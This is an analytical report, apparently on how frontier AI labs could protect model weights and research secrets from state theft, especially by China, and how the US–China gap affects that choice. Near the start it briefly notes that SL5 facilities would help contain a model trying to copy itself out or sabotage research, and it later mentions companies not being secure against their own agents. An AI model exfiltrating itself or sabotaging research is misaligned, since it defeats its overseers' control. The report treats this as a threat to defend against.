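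The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Such rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and shielding that keeps electronic signals inside. People enter through a small space between two locked doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

SL5 suits models that a company uses only internally, because customers can't reach a network that has no outside connection. RAND makes an exception in its version of SL5 for weights in commercial use, and says that protecting those to the same standard needs more research. The most suitable candidates are therefore unreleased models that speed up AI research, which are also among the most valuable to steal. Thiergart and colleagues had these models in mind, and a main reason they give for a company to have SL5 is that it is close to fully automating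 AI research.

The same barriers would help contain a model that tried to copy itself out or sabotage research. The draft counts this as a kind of insider threat but doesn't yet include defences designed specifically for it.

### Why it takes until 2028 or 2029

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft focuses on the requirements that take longest to meet, because a company can't meet them quickly once it needs to.

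An AI chip for SL5 must have a verifiable identity, run only authorised code, and protect the data in its memory even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do some of this but partly depend on a separate processor in the host computer, and chip-makers' commercial security guarantees usually exclude physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade the chip-maker to add them while the design can still be changed.

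Buildings are also hard to shield after construction, because the shielding has to form a continuous barrier through the walls, floor and ceiling. Arnold (2025) argues more broadly in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance within months.

Staffing takes time too. Only employees with the highest of five clearance levels could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. If people worked in an area around the clock, the two-person rule alone would require:

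168 hours a week × 2 people / 40 hours each = 8.4 employees

That means at least nine fully vetted employees for each area, plus more to cover holidays and escort everyone else. Private companies also can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, so the draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help. Rosen wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and expertise.

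The target of 2028 or 2029 is a goal rather than a forecast, because two problems may remain even if construction goes to plan. The developer has to screen all outside data for material meant to corrupt its models, and nobody can yet do that reliably against a sophisticated attacker. The draft also covers only part of what SL5 needs, and the Task Force expects to revise it significantly.

The Task Force wants companies to prepare early for SL5 so that they can switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. It doesn't expect them to work under SL5 rules as soon as the buildings are ready. But China's catch-up time is perhaps six to nine months. If a company decided to switch only after finishing a dangerous model, the model would have weaker protection for most of the period in which stealing it could help China catch up sooner. To avoid this, the company would have to decide before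 training ended.

### What it costs

RAND expects the cost and effort to rise significantly with each security level, but doesn't give a total. Spending on chips, buildings and guards starts years before SL5 is in use. Research mostly doesn't slow down until a company switches to the new rules, which is why the Task Force separates preparing for SL5 from activating it.

Many experts worry more about the loss of speed. Rosen told the Financial Times that tighter security would slow model improvement and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Under the rules for weight enclaves, for example, a researcher who wants to look inside a model has to write a program and have it tested and signed, instead of just typing a command and reading the result. The researcher then has to repeat the process for each follow-up question.

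RAND's experts disagreed about how many people need access to the weights. Some insisted that a company couldn't be secure unless it cut the number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or infeasible. Better software could ease the conflict by letting many researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

There is no good measurement of the slowdown, but if the rules made research 10 per cent slower for a year, the company would finish 1.2 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If they made research 25 per cent slower, the company would lose three months, a large part of an American lead that was only five to eight months in mid-2026. The loss would be smaller if the company moved only its most sensitive work into the enclaves, as the draft allows.

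### Known thefts

Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known. In 2024, RAND reported that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. There is no public evidence that a spy agency was behind either leak.

The best-known espionage case at an American AI company involved trade secrets rather than model weights. Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

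On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters. Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, sent nine companies letters about Chinese espionage and insiders, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*.

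The lack of known thefts by states is only weak evidence that none has happened. State hackers often stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told RAND that victims and governments had never disclosed the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about. How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public:

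chance of a theft, given no news = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Here *p* is the estimated chance, before considering the silence, that a theft had happened, and *d* is the chance that the public would have heard about it. If *p* is 30 per cent and the public would hear of nine thefts in ten, the silence reduces the chance of a theft to 4 per cent. If the public would hear of only two in ten, the chance is still 26 per cent. RAND's evidence suggests that the lower detection rate is closer to the truth for thefts by the most capable states.

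Anthropic says Chinese companies sent Claude millions of messages to distill it. They would have had much less reason to do this if they already had its weights, so they probably didn't have the weights of the models they were querying. But a Chinese intelligence agency could have a copy and keep it from them, as Beria kept stolen atomic secrets from most Soviet physicists.

Past breaches give little reason to think AI companies are unusually safe. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. An AI company at SL3 would be defending a more attractive target than many of those organisations were, and its protection would be designed for a weaker attacker.

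### Protecting research secrets

A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of model weights for months does nothing to protect a research secret. A few pages describing a training method might fill 10 kilobytes, which would take a hundredth of a second to send at 1 megabyte a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate scale for secrets, with five levels that match the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the corresponding protections for weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods, and adds further protections.

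The two lowest levels are ordinary good practice and would barely disrupt research. At level 3, a company would classify its information by sensitivity, divide its network into separate parts, check its suppliers and run a programme to detect disloyal staff. RAND thinks a company could do this and still be recognisably normal.

At Levels 4 and 5, researchers might work in shielded facilities separated by project, undergo vetting to government standards, and accept restrictions on travel and on whom they talk to. RAND expects these measures to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock up a file without controlling every conversation about how it was made. Some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

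A company doesn't have to protect its weights and its secret methods at the same level. It could aim for SL4 for the weights and only SL2 for the methods if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights, but any state that made a serious effort could then steal the methods.

The main principle at every level above the first is to let each employee know only what the job requires. AI makes this harder because a coding assistant that can read all of a company's software may reveal one team's secrets when someone on another team asks an innocent question. The company therefore has to restrict its own models' access as well as its employees'.

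## How the value of a theft depends on the gap

A determined state could probably steal the leading companies' weights, but how much the theft would matter depends on how soon the state could have built an equally good model itself. The calculations in this section show how the catch-up time, the kind of theft and the speed of research together affect a theft's value. They are illustrative, since most of the inputs are assumptions.

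### Months of early access

Suppose a state steals a model that its own developers would have matched L months later, and needs d months to put the stolen copy to use. Then:

months of early access = L − d, or zero if d is greater than L

The table takes one catch-up time from each of the three planning cases and assumes that d is one month.

| Case | Catch-up time (L) | Early access |
|---|---|---|
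| Near-parity | 2 months | 1 month |
| Steady lag | 9 months | 8 months |
| Widening lag | 18 months | 17 months |

L is measured from the day of the theft, so a month's delay in stealing the model shortens the thief's early access as much as an extra month of preparation does. In the steady case, a thief who takes the model three months after its developer finished it gets five months of early access instead of eight, and in the near-parity case the same thief gets none.

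One month is a reasonable guess for d only if the thief also has the code that runs the model or can easily rewrite it. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, an online discussion, one commenter guesses that a thief with only a labelled list of the model's numbers would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to get the model working, depending on how unusual its design is. A large team could finish many person-months of work in weeks, but millions of person-years would be out of reach. A secret, unusual design could therefore in principle make stolen weights useless, but a developer shouldn't count on this, because the commenter also thinks real thieves would probably steal important parts of the code.

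The near-parity case best supports Banerjee's doubts about the value of stolen weights, because a theft would give only one month of early access. But Chinese models were five to eight months behind in mid-2026. If catching up takes about that long, a theft would give four to seven months.

L can also be much longer for a particular model than for the frontier in general. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that some weights will always deserve protection, such as those of a model trained on very sensitive data. Brundage is responding to people who say that DeepSeek's cheap copy of OpenAI's o1 proved weights unimportant. No open-weight release would replace a model trained on secret government files, however small the general gap. The argument doesn't show that every frontier model deserves the same protection, and Brundage doesn't claim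 that it does.

A stolen model's age matters less for some kinds of misuse. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is still dangerous after its developer releases a better one. It stops giving the thief an advantage only when a model with the same ability and no effective safeguards is available to download.

### Weights alone, and weights with research secrets

Suppose a thief's own developers take six months to match the leader's latest model, and the thief can use stolen weights immediately. On the day of the theft, the thief is level with the leader. The stolen model is three months behind after three months and six months behind after six. By then the thief's own developers have matched it, so the theft no longer makes any difference.

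A thief who also has the research secrets can build the next model. Suppose its shortage of chips limits it to 0.8 of the leader's pace. It then loses a fifth of a month every month:

time to fall back to the old lag = L / (1 − pace) = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

| Months after the theft | Lag with weights only | Lag with weights and secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 0 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 0.6 months |
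| 6 | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| 30 | 6 months | 6 months |

Over the 30 months, the thief with only the weights is 5.4 months behind on average, barely better than if it had stolen nothing. The thief with both is three months behind.

The result depends heavily on the thief's pace after the theft. At half the leader's pace, the thief would be six months behind again after 12 months. At nine-tenths, this would take 60 months. The example assumes that the thief matched the leader's pace before the theft but can't afterwards. This is plausible because a follower can keep a steady distance by copying and distilling, but a developer close to the front has less to copy.

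Thirty months is probably too long for China. The compute formula predicts that a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would lag by about 12 months even if it knew all the leader's methods. A thief avoids this lag at first by training the stolen model further instead of starting from scratch. Once the leader trains a much larger model, the thief has to do the same with far fewer chips. It also needs new secrets, because one theft covers only what the leader knew at the time.

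Spies who stay in place could supply them. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimates that through 2026 about 2,000 people at the leading American company could see more than a tenth of each month's most important research secrets. Dean assumes that up to 1 per cent of them, or about 20 people, are passing information to China. This is a guess that starts from the rough share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, but even one well-placed spy could keep the thief up to date for years.

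Brundage suspects that protecting most research secrets would cost too much, but adds that those secrets are valuable only to someone with the hardware to use them. The formula supports the second point, because cutting the thief's pace from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens the benefit from 30 months to 12 even if no secrets are protected.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The discussion so far assumes that each month brings the same amount of progress. The pace will change if AI systems do much of the research. If the leader's pace rises fivefold, six months at the new pace bring as much progress as 5 × 6 = 30 months at the old one, so a follower six months behind lacks progress that used to take two and a half years.

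A thief who steals the model responsible for the faster pace can use it for research too. The gain depends on how much faster the thief works with the stolen model than with its own:

extra progress = (L − d) × (speed-up − 1)

The table gives the result in months of progress at the thief's normal pace, again with d of one month.

| Catch-up time | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
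|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 months | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 18 months | 8.5 | 17 | 68 |

Stealing a model that speeds up research fivefold is worth as much to a state two months behind as stealing one that speeds it up 1.5 times is to a state nine months behind. A small gap is therefore reassuring only while models don't speed up research much. The largest figures shouldn't be taken literally, because research would probably hit diminishing returns long before it made 68 months of extra progress.

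Fivefold is also hard to reach. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop, distinguishes between faster research on methods and faster progress overall. It attributes about half of recent progress to better methods and half to more computing power, and AI researchers don't make chips arrive any sooner. If research on methods goes ten times as fast, then:

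overall speed-up = (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5

By the same formula, a fivefold speed-up overall requires research on methods to go nine times as fast, and the time spent waiting for experiments may prevent that. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting for results, even infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the speed of its research, which would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. A ninefold speed-up in research would be possible only if waiting took up no more than a ninth of the laboratory's time to begin with.

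AI might reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, so the limit isn't fixed. But even in the scenario *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer speed up research on methods only fourfold. A new method also brings no benefit until somebody has trained a model with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which shares some authors with *AI 2027*, added this delay to its forecasting model and predicted somewhat slower acceleration as a result.

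### Whether the acceleration has begun

AI already speeds up programming at AI companies, though nobody knows by how much. The update collects several estimates. A study by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier, but they probably overestimate the benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario and the update, estimates that AI about doubles programming speed.

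Programming is only part of AI research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) points out that doubling the speed of programming speeds up research by much less, because experiments still need chips. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has privately estimated that AI makes all the human work in AI research about 1.7 times as productive. If laboratories spend half their time waiting for experiments, this becomes:

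speed-up of research on methods = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 1.7) = 1.26

overall speed-up = (1.26 + 1) / 2 = 1.13

If catching up takes six months and preparation takes one, the thief would gain 5 × 0.13 = 0.65 months of progress, or about three weeks. The true figure would be lower, because Chinese developers already get some of the same help from their own models. On this evidence, a model stolen in 2026 was worth much more for breaking into networks than for catching up in AI research.

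Public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also show no clear acceleration between September 2024 and September 2026. If progress has so far accelerated only in unreleased models, these scores would not show it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned on 4 December against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, but he was describing a danger he takes seriously, not reporting a measurement.

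Kokotajlo estimates that the gain in programming speed from AI doubles every five months. Starting from twice normal speed in August 2026 (a 100% gain), programmers would reach five times normal speed by June 2027 (a 400% gain). This extrapolates a short trend based largely on employees' impressions, and it covers only programming. Still, anyone planning security for 2027 has to allow for the possibility that a model will be worth far more to a thief than those of 2026.

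### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months. In early 2026 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-1, and stealing it would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. Chinese intelligence thinks it may have only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. So it waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on methods.

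The formula shows why a thief could gain more by waiting for a better model. With five months of early access, a thief that gained as much speed as OpenBrain would get 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 months of extra research from Agent-1 and 5 × 2 = 10 months from Agent-2. Having fewer chips would reduce both figures. If it reduced them by the same proportion, waiting would be worthwhile unless better security cut the chance of success by more than three-quarters. A company that improves its security slowly therefore gives a thief a reason to wait.

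By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind instead of six, but it advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. Its AI speeds up research on methods tenfold, while OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold. The shorter lag is misleading because each month now brings much more progress than a month did at the old pace.

| Period | Speed-up of research on methods | Overall speed-up | Progress at the old pace |
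|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the theft | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.25 to 2 times | 8 to 12 months |
| Two months to August 2027 | 10 to 25 times | 5.5 to 13 times | 11 to 26 months |

China's lag has fallen by two-thirds, but it probably has more progress to make up than before. The theft keeps China in the race but doesn't bring it level. The scenario also doesn't isolate the effect of the stolen weights, because Beijing pools nearly half the country's chips and keeps a spy at OpenBrain until August. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also from the AI Futures Project, has a similar plot in which China is more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. Because both scenarios come from the same organisation, the second doesn't independently support the idea.

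Some of the scenario's assumptions have held up well. In their own grading of it, its authors estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in August at 70 to 90 per cent. They called the six-month Chinese lag "basically right". The capabilities index suggested a lag of about four months, but they doubted this because China did not seem to have a match for Claude Mythos Preview by then.

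The prediction that Beijing would merge its AI companies' work by mid-2026 has not come true so far. The scenario's prediction that OpenBrain would reach SL3 security by mid-2026 may have been too optimistic. The August update expresses doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve that rating, because they aren't yet secure against their own AI agents, but says their weights may be better protected than the rest of their systems. The December *Financial Times* report raised similar doubts.

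By the update's calculation, AI will overtake human programmers in mid-2027 if progress continues at three-quarters of the scenario's pace. The theft in the scenario happens at roughly that stage. Real companies are therefore likely to have a model like Agent-2 before they have SL5, which supports the scenario's claim that a state could steal one. This doesn't show that a state will try, or that the stolen model would have the effect the scenario describes.

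### If weak security sets the gap

Early in 2025, Greenblatt argued that DeepSeek's success should hardly change anyone's view of how far behind China would be if very powerful AI arrived soon. He already expected China to steal the models that mattered, so the quality of its own research would make little difference.

He expected security to lag behind capability. AI that made research staff ten times as productive would probably have SL3 protection or less, and a state that wanted it could easily steal it. AI better than the top human experts might have up to SL4, and would probably be stolen too. He expected security good enough to stop a theft only after that. The two countries would then differ mainly in how many chips they had, how quickly they could adapt a stolen model and how well they used it.

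Theft can make the research gap irrelevant. Suppose American companies finish a much better model every six months, and China steals each one immediately and needs a month to put it to use. The best stolen model in use is then between one and seven months old, and four months old on average, whether China's own developers are 9 or 18 months behind.

Greenblatt was right that security would still be weak at the end of 2026, but there is no public evidence that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. For now, research, chips and distillation explain the gap better than theft does. His forecast concerns models that speed up research far more than today's do, and his argument is weaker if developers reach SL5 before those models arrive.

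Strong Chinese developers shorten the catch-up time L, which makes a theft less valuable, but Greenblatt notes that they would also need less time to adapt a stolen model. Suppose a weak industry would need 18 months to catch up on its own and six to adapt a stolen model, while a strong one would need six months to catch up and one to adapt the model. The theft would save the weak industry 12 months and the strong one five, so comparing only their catch-up times would exaggerate the difference.

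### Export controls and the incentive to steal

Chip export controls make a theft more valuable because they lengthen the time needed to catch up, and a theft can erase all of that added time. This is an inference from the model, though The Cipher Brief's warning about getting around the controls makes a similar point.

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has said that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If China would need that long to catch up on its own, stealing a model would save it five to eight of those months for that model.

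If tighter controls halved China's chips, the compute formula suggests that its catch-up time would lengthen from six months to nine. A theft would then give China access eight months early instead of five. Reducing the chance of a theft by ten percentage points would preserve an average of 0.8 months of the American lead instead of 0.5, so both the benefit of a theft to China and the value of good security would rise by 60 per cent.

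The controls partly limit what a thief can do with what it steals, because fewer chips mean slower research. If halving the chips also cut the pace of a thief with the research secrets from 0.8 of the leader's to 0.7, the thief would fall nine months behind after 9 / 0.3 = 30 months, the same time it took to fall six months behind under the looser controls. Greenblatt similarly concluded that if China is going to steal the models anyway, chip controls matter a great deal, but they have to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

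The controls can still delay China even though they increase its incentive to steal. Suppose they lengthen its catch-up time from six months to nine, the chance of a theft is 30 per cent, and a theft gives China the capability after one month. Without the controls, China waits an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 months. With them, and with the same chance of theft, it waits 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 months, so the controls still add about two of the three months. They would backfire only if the greater incentive made Chinese spies try so much harder that the chance of a theft rose above 56 per cent.

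## Choosing a level of security while the gap is uncertain

A company that wants SL5 protection in 2029 can't safely wait to find out whether China will be two months behind or 18, because it has to commit to chips and buildings years earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that developers on their current path will probably automate much of AI research before they reach SL5. The institute runs the task force and wants companies to act, but its warning is consistent with the security ratings of late 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

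The company therefore has to weigh the possible gaps against each other, using rough probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner estimates how many months of the American lead a theft would erase in the near-parity, steady and widening cases. All the inputs below are invented.

| Case | Probability | Months lost to a theft | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-parity | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
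| Steady lag | 50% | 7 | 3.5 |
| Widening lag | 25% | 18 | 4.5 |
| Average | | | 8.25 |

Suppose also that strong security cuts the chance of a theft from 50 to 10 per cent:

months saved = (0.5 − 0.1) × 8.25 = 3.3

The drawback of the security rules is slower research. If they slow American research by 10 per cent for a year, the delay is 1.2 months, and the security is clearly worthwhile. If they slow it by 25 per cent, the delay is three months, and the benefit of the security only slightly outweighs it.

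A month of lead may matter more in the widening case, because automated research would fit more progress into each month. If the planner counts each month in that case three times, the average loss rises to 0.25 + 3.5 + 13.5 = 17.25 months. The widening case accounts for 78 per cent of this, although it has only a one-in-four chance. Strong security then saves 6.9 months.

The planner has to weight the slowdown the same way, because slower research would waste the same valuable months. A slowdown of 1.2 months then counts as 1.8 on average. The benefit of security is now 3.8 times the loss from slower research, up from 2.75 times, so the extra weight strengthens the case for security by less than the jump from 3.3 to 6.9 suggests.

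### Which inputs change the decision

The next table changes one input at a time and counts every month equally. The last column gives the largest slowdown worth accepting for a year.

| Change to the example | Average loss in months | Months saved | Largest acceptable slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25 | 3.3 | 28% |
| A theft costs 2 months in the near-parity case | 8.5 | 3.4 | 28% |
| A theft costs 30 months in the widening case | 11.25 | 4.5 | 38% |
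| Probabilities of 50, 40 and 10% | 5.1 | 2.0 | 17% |
| Near-parity is certain | 1 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Chance of theft falls from 20 to 4% | 8.25 | 1.3 | 11% |
| Chance of theft falls only from 50 to 40% | 8.25 | 0.8 | 7% |

If the rules slow research by 10 per cent, strong security is worthwhile in every row except the one where near-parity is certain and the one where the security barely works. Doubling the loss in the near-parity case makes almost no difference. If the steady case stays twice as likely as the widening one, strong security remains worthwhile until the planner is about 80 per cent sure of near-parity. With a 25 per cent slowdown, that threshold falls to 33 per cent, so the size of the slowdown matters at least as much as the forecast of the gap. If the rules had to stay in force for two years to give the same protection, the acceptable slowdowns would halve.

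The least certain input is how much security reduces the chance of theft. RAND estimated that the most capable states would have a better than 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's software, while an amateur's chance would be below 20 per cent. But these estimates cover only one of 38 methods of attack, and nobody has published a measured chance of theft for a whole company.

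A single company also can't achieve the reduction in the example. Suppose three companies have equally good models and each has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights. The chance that a state steals at least one copy is:

1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent

If one of three companies cuts its own risk of theft to 4 per cent, the overall chance of a theft falls only to 39 per cent, because the thief can try the other two. If all three do so, it falls to 12 per cent. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends its fourth security level for models that can automate AI research, but says the whole field has to adopt it. A company that acts alone slows its own work and may lose customers to a less secure rival, which is a good argument for governments to require stronger security across the field.

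### Preparing before committing

A company can build SL5 facilities without working under SL5 rules straight away. If the rules slowed research by 25 per cent for a year, the company would lose three months of progress.

| Case | Months saved | Saved minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Near-parity | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Steady lag | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Widening lag | 7.2 | 4.2 |

A company that always applies the rules gains 0.3 months on average. One that prepares and then applies them only if the gap widens gains a quarter of 4.2 months, or 1.05 months. An unprepared company can't do this, because it would need years of construction after the gap began to widen.

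Preparation is therefore worthwhile even for a company that thinks SL5 is too expensive to use today, although the example leaves out the cost of preparing. The company also has to recognise that the gap is widening before a thief acts, and Thiergart and colleagues allow up to six months to switch on the full protection.

### Misreading the gap

In the example, the average loss is 8.25 months, and more than half of it comes from the case in which the gap widens. A planner who looked only at the average could mistake it for a steady lag. Someone who planned only for a steady lag would reject SL5 at a 25 per cent slowdown and see no reason to prepare for it.

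Treating theft and the gap as independent is another mistake, since a state has more reason to steal when it is further behind. Suppose the chance of theft without strong security is 20 per cent in the near-parity case, 50 in the steady case and 80 in the widening case. The average is still 50 per cent, but the expected loss is higher:

0.25 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 7 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 18 = 5.4 months

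Multiplying the averages gives only 4.1. If security again prevents four-fifths of thefts, it saves 4.3 months instead of 3.3.

Weak security can also be one reason the gap is small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen advances to hold the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Those figures are well above the lag that Epoch AI and others have measured, and the essay doesn't show how much theft contributes. But if leaks do help China stay close, a company that relaxed its security because the gap was small would be giving up something that might widen it.

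One strong Chinese release does not prove that security no longer matters. Suppose a release that looks level with the American leaders has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the near-parity case, 50 per cent in the steady case and 20 per cent in the widening case. Seeing one should raise the planner's probability of near-parity from 25 to 43 per cent and lower the probability of a widening lag from 25 to just under 10 per cent. The average loss then falls to 5.5 months, and strong security still saves 2.2 months. Kimi K3 was such a release, and it fell to ninth place within two months.

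### A lead as time to slow down

So far the example has treated a lead as valuable in itself, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use some of it for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that they have time to understand and control their models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 such a delay would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weaker models of the time.

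Amodei says the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese developers who kept going would otherwise pull ahead. If they kept their old pace, then:

time until China draws level = lead / fraction by which the Americans slow down

If the Americans have an eight-month lead and slow down by a quarter, they use up the lead in 32 months. By then they have made 24 months' worth of progress, so they have delayed their models by eight months. If they slow down by half, they use up the lead in 16 months, and the delay is again eight months. The delay can never exceed the lead, so a lead of five to eight months doesn't provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

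But Chinese developers probably wouldn't keep their old pace. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. Restricting the chips or methods that American companies use in research would shrink the American lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

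Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because American companies have more computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could then match the Chinese company's speed with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security work. The 1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5, and the argument depends on research speed continuing to follow this relationship as a company adds chips.

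Theft would undermine both arguments. Suppose the lead is eight months, and a theft would cut it to one. A 50 per cent chance of theft leaves the United States an average of 4.5 months to use for a slowdown, while a 10 per cent chance leaves 7.3. A slowdown also keeps stolen weights useful for longer, because better American models arrive later. Parrack calls a lead illusory if another state could take it overnight, and sees a slower pace as a chance to improve security. Amodei also wants stronger protection against model theft, along with limits on chips and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

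Qian objected in December 2026 that the people who want a bigger lead before slowing down don't say how big it should be. Amodei's answer is "as large as possible". Qian fears that getting further ahead first will become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of AI development.

It is possible to name a figure:

lead needed = delay wanted × share of it that China doesn't match + margin for error

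Suppose the goal is a 12-month delay with a two-month margin for error. If China slows down half as much as the United States, the United States needs an eight-month lead. If China doesn't slow down at all, it needs a 14-month lead. ChinaTalk estimates the current lead at eight or nine months, including two for unreleased models, which would be enough in the first case but not in the second. The decision therefore depends more on how much Chinese progress relies on American models than on a month or two of measurement error.

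Qian thinks anxiety drives the argument more than benchmarks do, so putting a number on the gap might not settle it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is supposed to be in and how a small advantage in models would produce military domination. Industry, energy and alliances matter too, and AI powerful enough to make them irrelevant might escape American control. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has rejected any slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

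### Secrecy, rivalry and agreed limits

Measures that one country considers defensive can look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the criticism that Amodei ignores this dilemma and makes conflict more likely by emphasising hostility towards China. Chinese state media did react badly to the plan for a slowdown. The *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

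Beijing can also retaliate. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Washington's main difficulty is that tougher measures could lead China to restrict rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

This is a better argument against chip controls than against guarding weights, which takes nothing away from China that it already has. The secrecy involved can still raise tension, because China couldn't see whether American developers were slowing down, as they claimed, or speeding up.

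Agreed limits would need some way to check compliance. Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company and ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Amodei also welcomes a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents but would keep the export controls. The hotline is useful after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

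Protecting weights could make a stricter agreement possible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware that keeps weights in one place could let countries make verifiable promises about where and how they use their models. An agreement without such protection would be fragile, because if both countries limited their training runs, stealing a model would become one of the few ways to get ahead without a training run that inspectors might notice.

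### Reasons that don't depend on China's timing

Even if Chinese developers drew level tomorrow, criminals and smaller states would still be unable to build a frontier model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups would take to get a comparable model if a developer kept its own closed. In the baseline, a well-resourced adversary needs 1.05 years on average. After a year, the chance that it still has nothing comparable is:

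e^(−0.95) = 39 per cent

For an opportunistic criminal with no other source, the chance is close to 100 per cent. The criminal would therefore gain far more than the well-resourced adversary if the weights were published, or stolen and then posted online. The 1.05 years is an assumption, but the difference between the groups doesn't depend on its exact value.

Keeping AI closed also has a drawback in the same model. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, need 1.43 years to get a substitute, longer than the well-resourced adversary needs. A company can reduce this problem by giving defenders access through its own servers, without leaving the weights exposed.

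The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief who has removed the safeguards from stolen weights also escapes the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to release models carefully. This reason to protect weights weakens if a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model, because a criminal can download it and has less need of stolen weights. But Beijing may stop such releases, and Chinese models are further behind in some dangerous skills, such as hacking, than their overall scores suggest.

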